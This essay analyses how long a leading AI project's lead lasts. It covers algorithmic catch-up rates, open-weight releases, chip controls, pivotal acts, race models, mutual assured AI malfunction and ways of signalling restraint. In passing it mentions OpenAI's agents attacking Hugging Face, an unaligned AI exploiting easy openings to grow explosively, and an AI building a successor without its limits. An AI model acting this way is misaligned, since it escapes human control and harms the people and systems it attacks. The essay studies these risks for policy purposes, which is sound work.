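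Recent estimates suggest the access effect is fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that the computing power needed to train a model of fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets higher figures by tracking the models that reached each score on the Artificial Analysis index with the least training compute. It finds a yearly fall of 16-fold or almost 60-fold, depending on how the trends are averaged. For the following year, it forecasts a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

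A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the method was unreliable because its results for different capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Later models may also be tuned more to benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Removing two models that the reader suspected were distorting the results reduced the higher of the two averages from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the lower one unchanged.

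*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates, of roughly three- to fourfold a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), is for the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. Tenfold a year seems a reasonable working figure for training, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

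If the requirement falls *f*-fold a year, a project with 1/*K* of the computing power that the first builder used has to wait

log *K* / log *f*

years. At tenfold a year, a project with a hundredth of the first builder's computing power needs two years. It needs 14 months if the requirement falls fiftyfold a year and more than six and a half years if it only halves. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait for a project with a fixed budget.

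Meanwhile, the best-funded projects keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued and better methods made computing power ten times as effective every year, then after two years a project with a hundredth of Anthropic's current budget could build what Anthropic can build now. But Anthropic would have 1,600 times that project's computing power, up from 100 times at the start.

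A larger advantage in computing power helps the leader only if more computing power still produces better AI. Pilz and colleagues note that progress on some tasks reaches a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so more computing power brought little benefit. If the abilities a leader needs to stop rivals had such a ceiling, followers would catch up in those abilities while their number kept growing.

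Caution at the leading project doesn't prevent this spread. Even if the leader recognises that a type of system is uncontrollable and declines to deploy it, the cost of building one will keep falling until somebody less careful can afford it.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without paying to train it. The developer can delete the file from its own website but not from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. If the model were itself dangerous, the number of groups able to run it could rise from a handful to thousands within days, and stopping the developer would not stop the other groups from running it.

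Those groups would still have to pay to run the model, but that cost is falling too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between 2024 and 2025. For the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science, it fell about 31-fold a year.

The open-weight models released in 2026 were all some way behind the best closed ones, though by very different amounts:

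| Model | Developer | Release | Distance from the best closed models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 27 January | 6 points on a general index |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | 11 February | 9 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | 20 April | 6 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 23 October | 59% against 85% on a private software test |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 29 October | 39% against 85% |
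| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December | 65% against 85% |

The first three rows use scores from Epoch AI and compare each model with the best American model on sale at the time. The software test comes from Amazon (2026), which drew the tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training. The 85% is the score of Claude Opus 5.5, which is not Anthropic's strongest model, so the real gap may be larger.

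The gap also depends heavily on the task. On one public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 78% to 71%. On a set of scientific tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 36%, Ergo 21% and Mistral Large 4 3%. Large 4 came fifth of the seven open models in Amazon's private test, and *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls it "mid-pack", although Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. A dangerous system might need scientific ability more than coding skill. If so, open models are further from being dangerous than their coding scores suggest.

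Anyone who wants to prevent such a release has to act before publication. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral showed Large 4 to the public on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before releasing the weights. Mistral released them on 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Until that day, Mistral could still have withheld the weights if the testers had found a serious danger.

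Restrictions on closed models may make open ones more popular. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

A published model stays the same unless someone trains it further. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch's index in April, while the best closed model had reached 166 by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Defenders can study a published model and prepare for what it can do, so an open release is most dangerous if it is far ahead of the world's defences.

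### Does the leader need one decisive act?

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a leading project has only a limited time before others catch up. He estimated that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five other projects would be able to as well. Weaker projects with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power would follow. If all the strongest projects held back together, they would only postpone this deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. He calls for a pivotal act because of this deadline.

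Pilz and colleagues partly support this. They expect a joint pause to work only while few projects have access to the dangerous capability, because a long pause gives more projects time to reach it. If a leader had an independent 95% chance of stopping each of the five other projects in Yudkowsky's scenario, it would stop all five 77% of the time.

In a reply from the same year, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that AI could permanently disempower humanity but calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive on its own. They could advance alignment research, provide convincing evidence of the risk, and take up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already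 repaired insecure computers and taken the profitable work, a newcomer has less to exploit.

Christiano also doubts that a company could carry out a pivotal act. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would see that as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. Christiano thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to work, even though an international agreement not to build powerful AI would be very hard to reach. The essay *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also favors a process shared among many institutions.

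The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's approach. Suppose that 30 projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is then 21%. If better alignment methods and stronger defences cut each project's risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to 86%. Many modest measures can therefore do as much as a decisive act, but together they have to make each project ten times safer, and keep doing so as more projects start.

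Events in 2026 lend some support to both sides. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in 16 days, so Yudkowsky's two years may be too long. But the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development. Christiano hoped for this kind of response to evidence, though it has not yet produced binding limits. Christiano has the better case as long as a project's failures are small enough to learn from, and Yudkowsky does if the first serious failure is fatal.

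### Can control of chips keep the window open?

Controlling chips looks like the best way to limit the number of capable projects, because projects in different countries often use the same suppliers. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, but on about 4,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. The training took about two months, or just under six million chip-hours. Even at $10 per chip-hour, that would have cost less than $60 million, under 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. Stopping projects of this size through chip controls would require tracking fairly small numbers of chips.

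Suppose that a control works perfectly and holds every outside project at a fixed amount of computing power. It stops working when the falling requirement reaches that amount. The formula for a project's waiting time also shows how long the control lasts:

| Computing power needed at the start, compared with the limit | Requirement halves each year | Falls tenfold | Falls fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
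| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 2 years | 14 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 3 years | 21 months |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds only one year at the middle rate. For stopping rival projects to remain possible for a decade, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the improvement of methods as well.

The table may be too pessimistic in one respect. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a newer model design needed about a sixth as much computing power as an older one in small training runs. In runs that used about 30 times as much computing power, it needed only one twenty-sixth as much as the older design. If better methods generally help large projects more than small ones, a project short of chips would catch up more slowly than the average rate suggests. But the experiment used far less computing power than a modern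 model needs, so the pattern may not hold at full scale.

In practice, some chips would also get past a control, as they do today. A ban on new sales does little to stop a project that already has enough chips. The control has to begin before the project has them, which may be before anyone can show that the system is dangerous.

Chip controls are least effective against a large state. Suppose stricter controls gave the United States the elevenfold advantage in computing power over China that Anthropic cites, and the computing power needed to train a dangerous system fell tenfold a year. If training the first such system took every American chip, China could train one after about a year by pooling all its chips. If it took only a tenth of American chips, China could do so within about two weeks. Both figures assume that China's methods are as good as American ones and that its supply of chips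 doesn't grow. An American lead in methods would lengthen the delay.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest users of computing power can address the worst risks "at least for a time". At today's apparent rates, that time is probably a year or two for small and medium-sized projects, and less for a state that concentrates its resources. Even so, if the leader had a 95% chance of stopping each rival project, a control that kept the number of rivals at three instead of 30 would raise its chance of stopping them all from 21% to 86%. But the remaining three would probably be the richest and best protected. If the leader had only a 50% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all three would be 12.5%.

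## Does readiness to strike first shorten the leader's own lead?

A follower that expects an attack may speed up, hide its work, steal the leader's models or attack first. A leader that shows it is ready to strike may therefore shorten the lead it was trying to protect.

### How followers can respond

Suppose a follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader's officials start saying publicly that they will not let any rival get that far. The follower's government concludes that the leader will either stop the follower's project or use a growing lead to dominate the follower.

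The follower's government pools its laboratories' chips and drops some safety tests. If its project then works a third faster, the leader's 12-month lead shrinks to nine months. The government also moves its best system to a secret site. If that hides two months of progress, the leader believes it has nine months but has seven. Sabotage that halts the leader's research for three months cuts the gap to four. Together, these modest responses remove two thirds of the lead. If the follower steals the leader's model weights, the gap immediately falls to almost nothing.

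The leader now has a stronger reason to strike soon, and its preparations may alarm the follower further. Suppose that each month of lost lead makes the leader act in ways that cost it another *k* months. An initial loss of *x* months then grows to

*x* / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, an initial loss of two months grows to four. If *k* is 0.8, it grows to ten, and if *k* is one or more, the losses continue until the lead is gone. If threats make followers slow down, *k* is negative and the initial loss shrinks. Nobody has measured *k*, and most of the disagreement about showing readiness to strike is about whether *k* is positive.

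In his 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch warned that a laboratory planning to use its AI to shut down everyone else's gives outsiders good reason to treat it as a threat, which makes a hostile race more likely. The plan can do this damage years before the laboratory can carry it out. Foreign governments may also blame the laboratory's own government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

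### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry can use up a lead. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

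Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower gambles if the first amount is larger, which happens when

*s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most Δ/*e* if it wants to stay ahead. In the table, a lead of 1 would equal the whole advantage that a team could gain by dropping all its safety work:

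| Lead | Enmity of 0.25 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% safe | 50% safe | 25% safe |
| 0.5 | 100% safe | 100% safe | 50% safe |

Once the lead is too small for full safety, doubling enmity reduces the safety of the leader's AI as much as halving the lead does. A threat to strike probably raises enmity, so it can make the leader's own AI more dangerous even if the follower makes no extra progress.

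In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rivals' capabilities can tell how much safety it has to give up to win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information can also reduce competition, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart. States that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

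Revealing a two-year lead might therefore reduce the danger, while revealing a six-week lead might increase it. A leader would find it hard to reveal only long leads, because rivals would soon take silence to mean a short one. These results cover cutting corners on safety but not attacks, and a follower that discovers it is two years behind may give up racing and turn to sabotage.

Hostility also matters in a later paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*. There, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A very hostile follower that is close behind may gamble by using the technology early.

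An experiment gives these models some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. This is weak evidence about states, because governments have advisers, voters and far more to lose than people in a game. But it suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind, even if they were not reckless to begin with.

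### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Followers can also use preemption against the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

The argument applies even to a leader with good intentions. Rivals have reason to stop it because it could dominate everyone else if it controlled a superintelligence, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it lost control of one. They would probably start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

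The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate, but in MAIM the attack comes first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They expect states to behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it, and want to make the result more stable. Governments would agree on steps of escalation, discuss which kinds of AI development they will not tolerate, and inspect one another's data centres. AI research that runs without people is the clearest candidate for prohibition.

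If this theory is right, part of a long lead may be useless. Let *F* be the time until the follower catches up and *A* the time until it attacks. The leader can work undisturbed for

min(*F*, *A*).

A leader that is 12 months ahead has only five months if its rival will attack in month five. Extending the lead to 24 months would not help, and might persuade the rival to attack in month three.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely this is by splitting the theory into three claims. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which Delaney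 treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the first two claims are enough for a six-month delay, and their product is 42%. These are one analyst's guesses, but a six-month delay would be about as long as America's entire current lead over China.

### How much time would the threat of sabotage leave?

David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, objects that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts this takes months to years, and that governments could set an earlier limit if necessary. If the final stage takes only weeks, frightened rivals have to attack before it begins, perhaps while the leader's systems are still fairly harmless. A final stage of two years would let them wait for better evidence and give the leader longer to work.

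The threat could also make the leader hurry. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. It would have a reason to rush through the last months of development, when it most needs to be careful. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would attempt this if it expected strong resistance. That is plausible for a leader whose rivals can see its work, but less so for one that thinks it can finish in secret.

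Nobody knows exactly what would trigger an attack. Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power in such small steps that no single one would seem to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But this uncertainty also shortens the time the leader can safely count on. If an attack could come at any point between month four and month 12, a leader that wants to be safe has to finish its work by month four.

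The leader could protect its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to add years to construction. Large data centres are also difficult to put underground because they give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protections that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends that governments hide, disperse and defend their AI facilities. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

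Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if protection stops cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles are the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it was mistaken about what was happening inside. Such protection may therefore spare the leader many small interruptions but leave a greater risk of war. A leader only six months ahead would also fall behind long before it finished the years of construction this protection requires.

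A shorter lead may make an attack less likely. Delaney points out that if China expects to copy American models soon after they appear, it has no need to destroy them. Russia has more reason to attack, because it has little prospect of catching up. A leader that stops all theft and distillation lengthens its lead but deprives its rivals of a peaceful way to keep up, so it should expect them to consider sabotage more seriously. Better security against theft is still worthwhile, because a careless thief could build the system the leader fears.

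Sabotage cannot hold back a determined project forever. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better methods and chips would eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres. MAIM might therefore give defenders some years, but everyone else would have that extra time as well as the leader.

### Does a race for dominance defeat its own purpose?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also give countries reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, the others have good reason to go to war before it arrives. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even if a country won and kept control of the system, a small group within that country might hold all the power, which would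 endanger the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the leader's own behaviour affects whether rivals race, in answer to the usual reply that rivals will race anyway. In one version of their argument, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter, but they can be used to illustrate how much depends on the rival's reaction.

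Let *x* be the chance that the rival races if the leader holds back, and *y* the chance if the leader races. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *x*), and racing is worth 3 − 2*y*. Holding back is better if

*y* > 1.5*x*.

If the rival has a 20% chance of racing anyway, holding back is worth 2.4 to the leader. Racing is worth 2.5 if it raises that chance to 25%, but only 2.2 if it raises the chance to 40%. On these numbers, a leader that believes its rival is certain to race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they think no rival's decision is fixed. The leader therefore needs good evidence about its rival's plans before it acts on the assumption that the rival will race, since acting on that assumption could cause the rival to race.

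### Can a leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten rivals' survival. They ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would never do this, in order to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. The promise could still allow the United States to stop an AI system that nobody can control, but rivals would have to believe that it would not use that danger as an excuse to trample them.

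Talk alone costs nothing, so it proves little. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which are actions that carry some price, and sort them by when the price falls due:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
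| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but restraint earns the money back | Assets that a third party holds | The assets may be worth less than dominance |

The examples for sunk and installment costs come from ordinary diplomacy, where a state wants to show that it will fight, and these signals fail when it wants to show that it won't. Suppose that a leader would lose 30 in a preventive war, and that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would give up as much as 130, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. An aggressive leader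 will therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so rivals learn nothing from seeing it made.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 100 in this example. Patell and Guest call the difficulty of keeping the penalty that large the power shift problem. Advanced AI could make the leader so rich that a fine that looks enormous today would hardly matter. It could also make the leader so strong that other countries could not punish it.

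Intentions can change too, which they call the type shift problem. An election may bring in a more aggressive government, or the same government may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, *c* what a preventive war would cost the follower, and *V* what the follower would lose if the leader trampled it. The follower holds back only if

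*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If *c* is 30 and *V* is 100, the follower can tolerate a 30% chance of betrayal. Suppose the leader has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year and never turns back. The chance that it has turned aggressive passes 30% in the seventh year, or in the fourth if the yearly chance is 10%. So a promise could be good enough for a lead of a few months or years but not for permanent dominance. Patell and Guest also note that restraint only has to last until the situation changes, for instance when the follower catches up. A leader with a short lead can therefore make credible promises more easily.

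Patell and Guest also consider a strategy of restraint far more practical when rivals are uncertain than when they are sure of the worst. A rival may be unsure whether AI can produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States would get one, and whether it would use that advantage for trampling. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total risk is 12.5%, well below the 30% that the rival tolerates.

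### Making an attack impossible

A leader could also offer what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee by removing its own ability to trample others. It might build AI systems that lack the most threatening skills, or that refuse to use them even when their operator tells them to. If rivals could verify this, they would not need to trust the leader's intentions.

One obstacle is that developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse requests. Another is that rivals would have to inspect every advanced system they knew about and be satisfied that there were no secret ones. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Preventing that would mean fixing some of the AI's goals through every later generation, which would make it harder to correct goals that turned out to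 be wrong.

Inspections could also shorten the leader's lead, because inspectors might learn how it builds its models. The leader would have to weigh that loss against the months it might otherwise lose to a rival's sabotage. Controls built into chips could enforce some limits, but the technology may take several years to develop. A leader that is six months ahead can't rely on them unless work on them starts much earlier.

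Some measures would be quicker. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, limit the secrecy of weapons programmes that use AI, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough to reassure rivals, but that several together might be. Some could backfire, because rivals might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

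Their more speculative ideas include:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** Some weapons would work only after an enemy attacked, or would switch themselves off on entering a rival's territory. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with the rest.
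- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike by the United States would trigger damage to its own assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. A false alarm could be disastrous.

Escrow fits the problem of a temporary lead best. The leader could keep using its chips, so it would not have to slow down, and the arrangement could last as long as the lead did. But a leader strong enough to defeat its rival might also be able to take the chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them first. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these three ideas today.

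### Living with a rival's progress

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. Because the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, Mazarr also calls for better intelligence on rivals' AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all a society that can withstand attacks and accidents. Some of this protection would cover AI facilities, so that neither side could expect a first strike to succeed.

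Frelinger and Mueller's proposed rideout strategy also relies on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They draw on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Both plans would make a lead less important. A country that can survive its rival's success has less reason to attack beforehand, and the rival has less reason to fear an attack. Mazarr's plan depends more on promises, and on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no point at which one side can suddenly dominate. A promise never to preempt would also be dangerous if a follower were about to switch on a system it could not control. The two governments could make an exception for that case but would need to agree on what counted as evidence of it.

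Resilience works even if the rival doesn't believe any promises. The leader also needs it against an uncontrolled AI system, which would ignore promises.

### Is China racing?

There is little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from looser regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that talent still moves between countries and that many leading models are open-weight, which would be odd in an all-out race for dominance.

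Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials see the AI competition as gradual. Chinese experts consider using AI throughout the economy as important as having the best model, and they do not think China is approaching a point of decisive disadvantage. If that is right, Beijing has little reason to strike at American laboratories now.

This evidence is limited because a secret government project would not show up in the behaviour of companies that publish their weights, and because Chinese views may have changed as American laboratories began to report faster research. Rendall and colleagues cite press coverage that people in China had begun to talk more openly about superintelligence by late 2025. They worry most that China may start to race because Americans keep insisting that it already is.

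China's responses to American measures have been mixed. China is investing in chips, and its companies are using restricted hardware abroad and copying American models. All of this shortens the American lead, though much of it might have happened without American pressure. Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal for slower development, but it has proposed its own export controls on some AI hacking tools.

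In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. It could save time in a crisis, for example if an American training run failed and Washington had to find out whether China had sabotaged it. The agreement also shows that Beijing was willing to cooperate on accidents while it objected to American controls.

So far, China has responded to American pressure more with self-reliance and copying than with military threats. But that pressure has consisted mainly of trade restrictions and accusations, so the response gives little indication of what China would do if the United States said it was prepared to destroy Chinese data centres.

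### When visible strength deters

The argument for showing strength is that a follower may race whatever the leader does. If so, restraint gives the follower extra time, and only fear of losing its investment might slow it down. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a clear lead and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A clear American commitment to retaliate might also deter the sabotage that MAIM predicts, which would let the leader use more of its lead.

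Race models partly support this view. States that know they are far apart compete less, and a weak follower may not gamble on a dangerous technology. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader be safer, but its safety depends on the ratio of its lead to its rival's enmity (Δ/*e*), so a policy that doubles both leaves it no safer. Strength therefore helps most when the leader can build it without appearing to threaten anyone.

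Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would give the United States the time it needs. The plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. Once it had superintelligence, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without suffering unacceptable damage. A rival that expected to be coerced or disarmed would have good reason to act while the American lead was still small.

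Threats work better if the follower can avoid punishment by changing its behaviour. If the leader threatens to attack any rival that gets close, even a careful follower gains nothing from caution. If the leader threatens only projects that fail agreed safety tests, followers have a reason to pass them, provided that the leader takes the same tests and leaves careful projects alone.

The leader can also offer the follower a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. If being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that wants a deal may therefore have to offer one before its lead peaks, while the follower can still hope to catch up and has something to give up.
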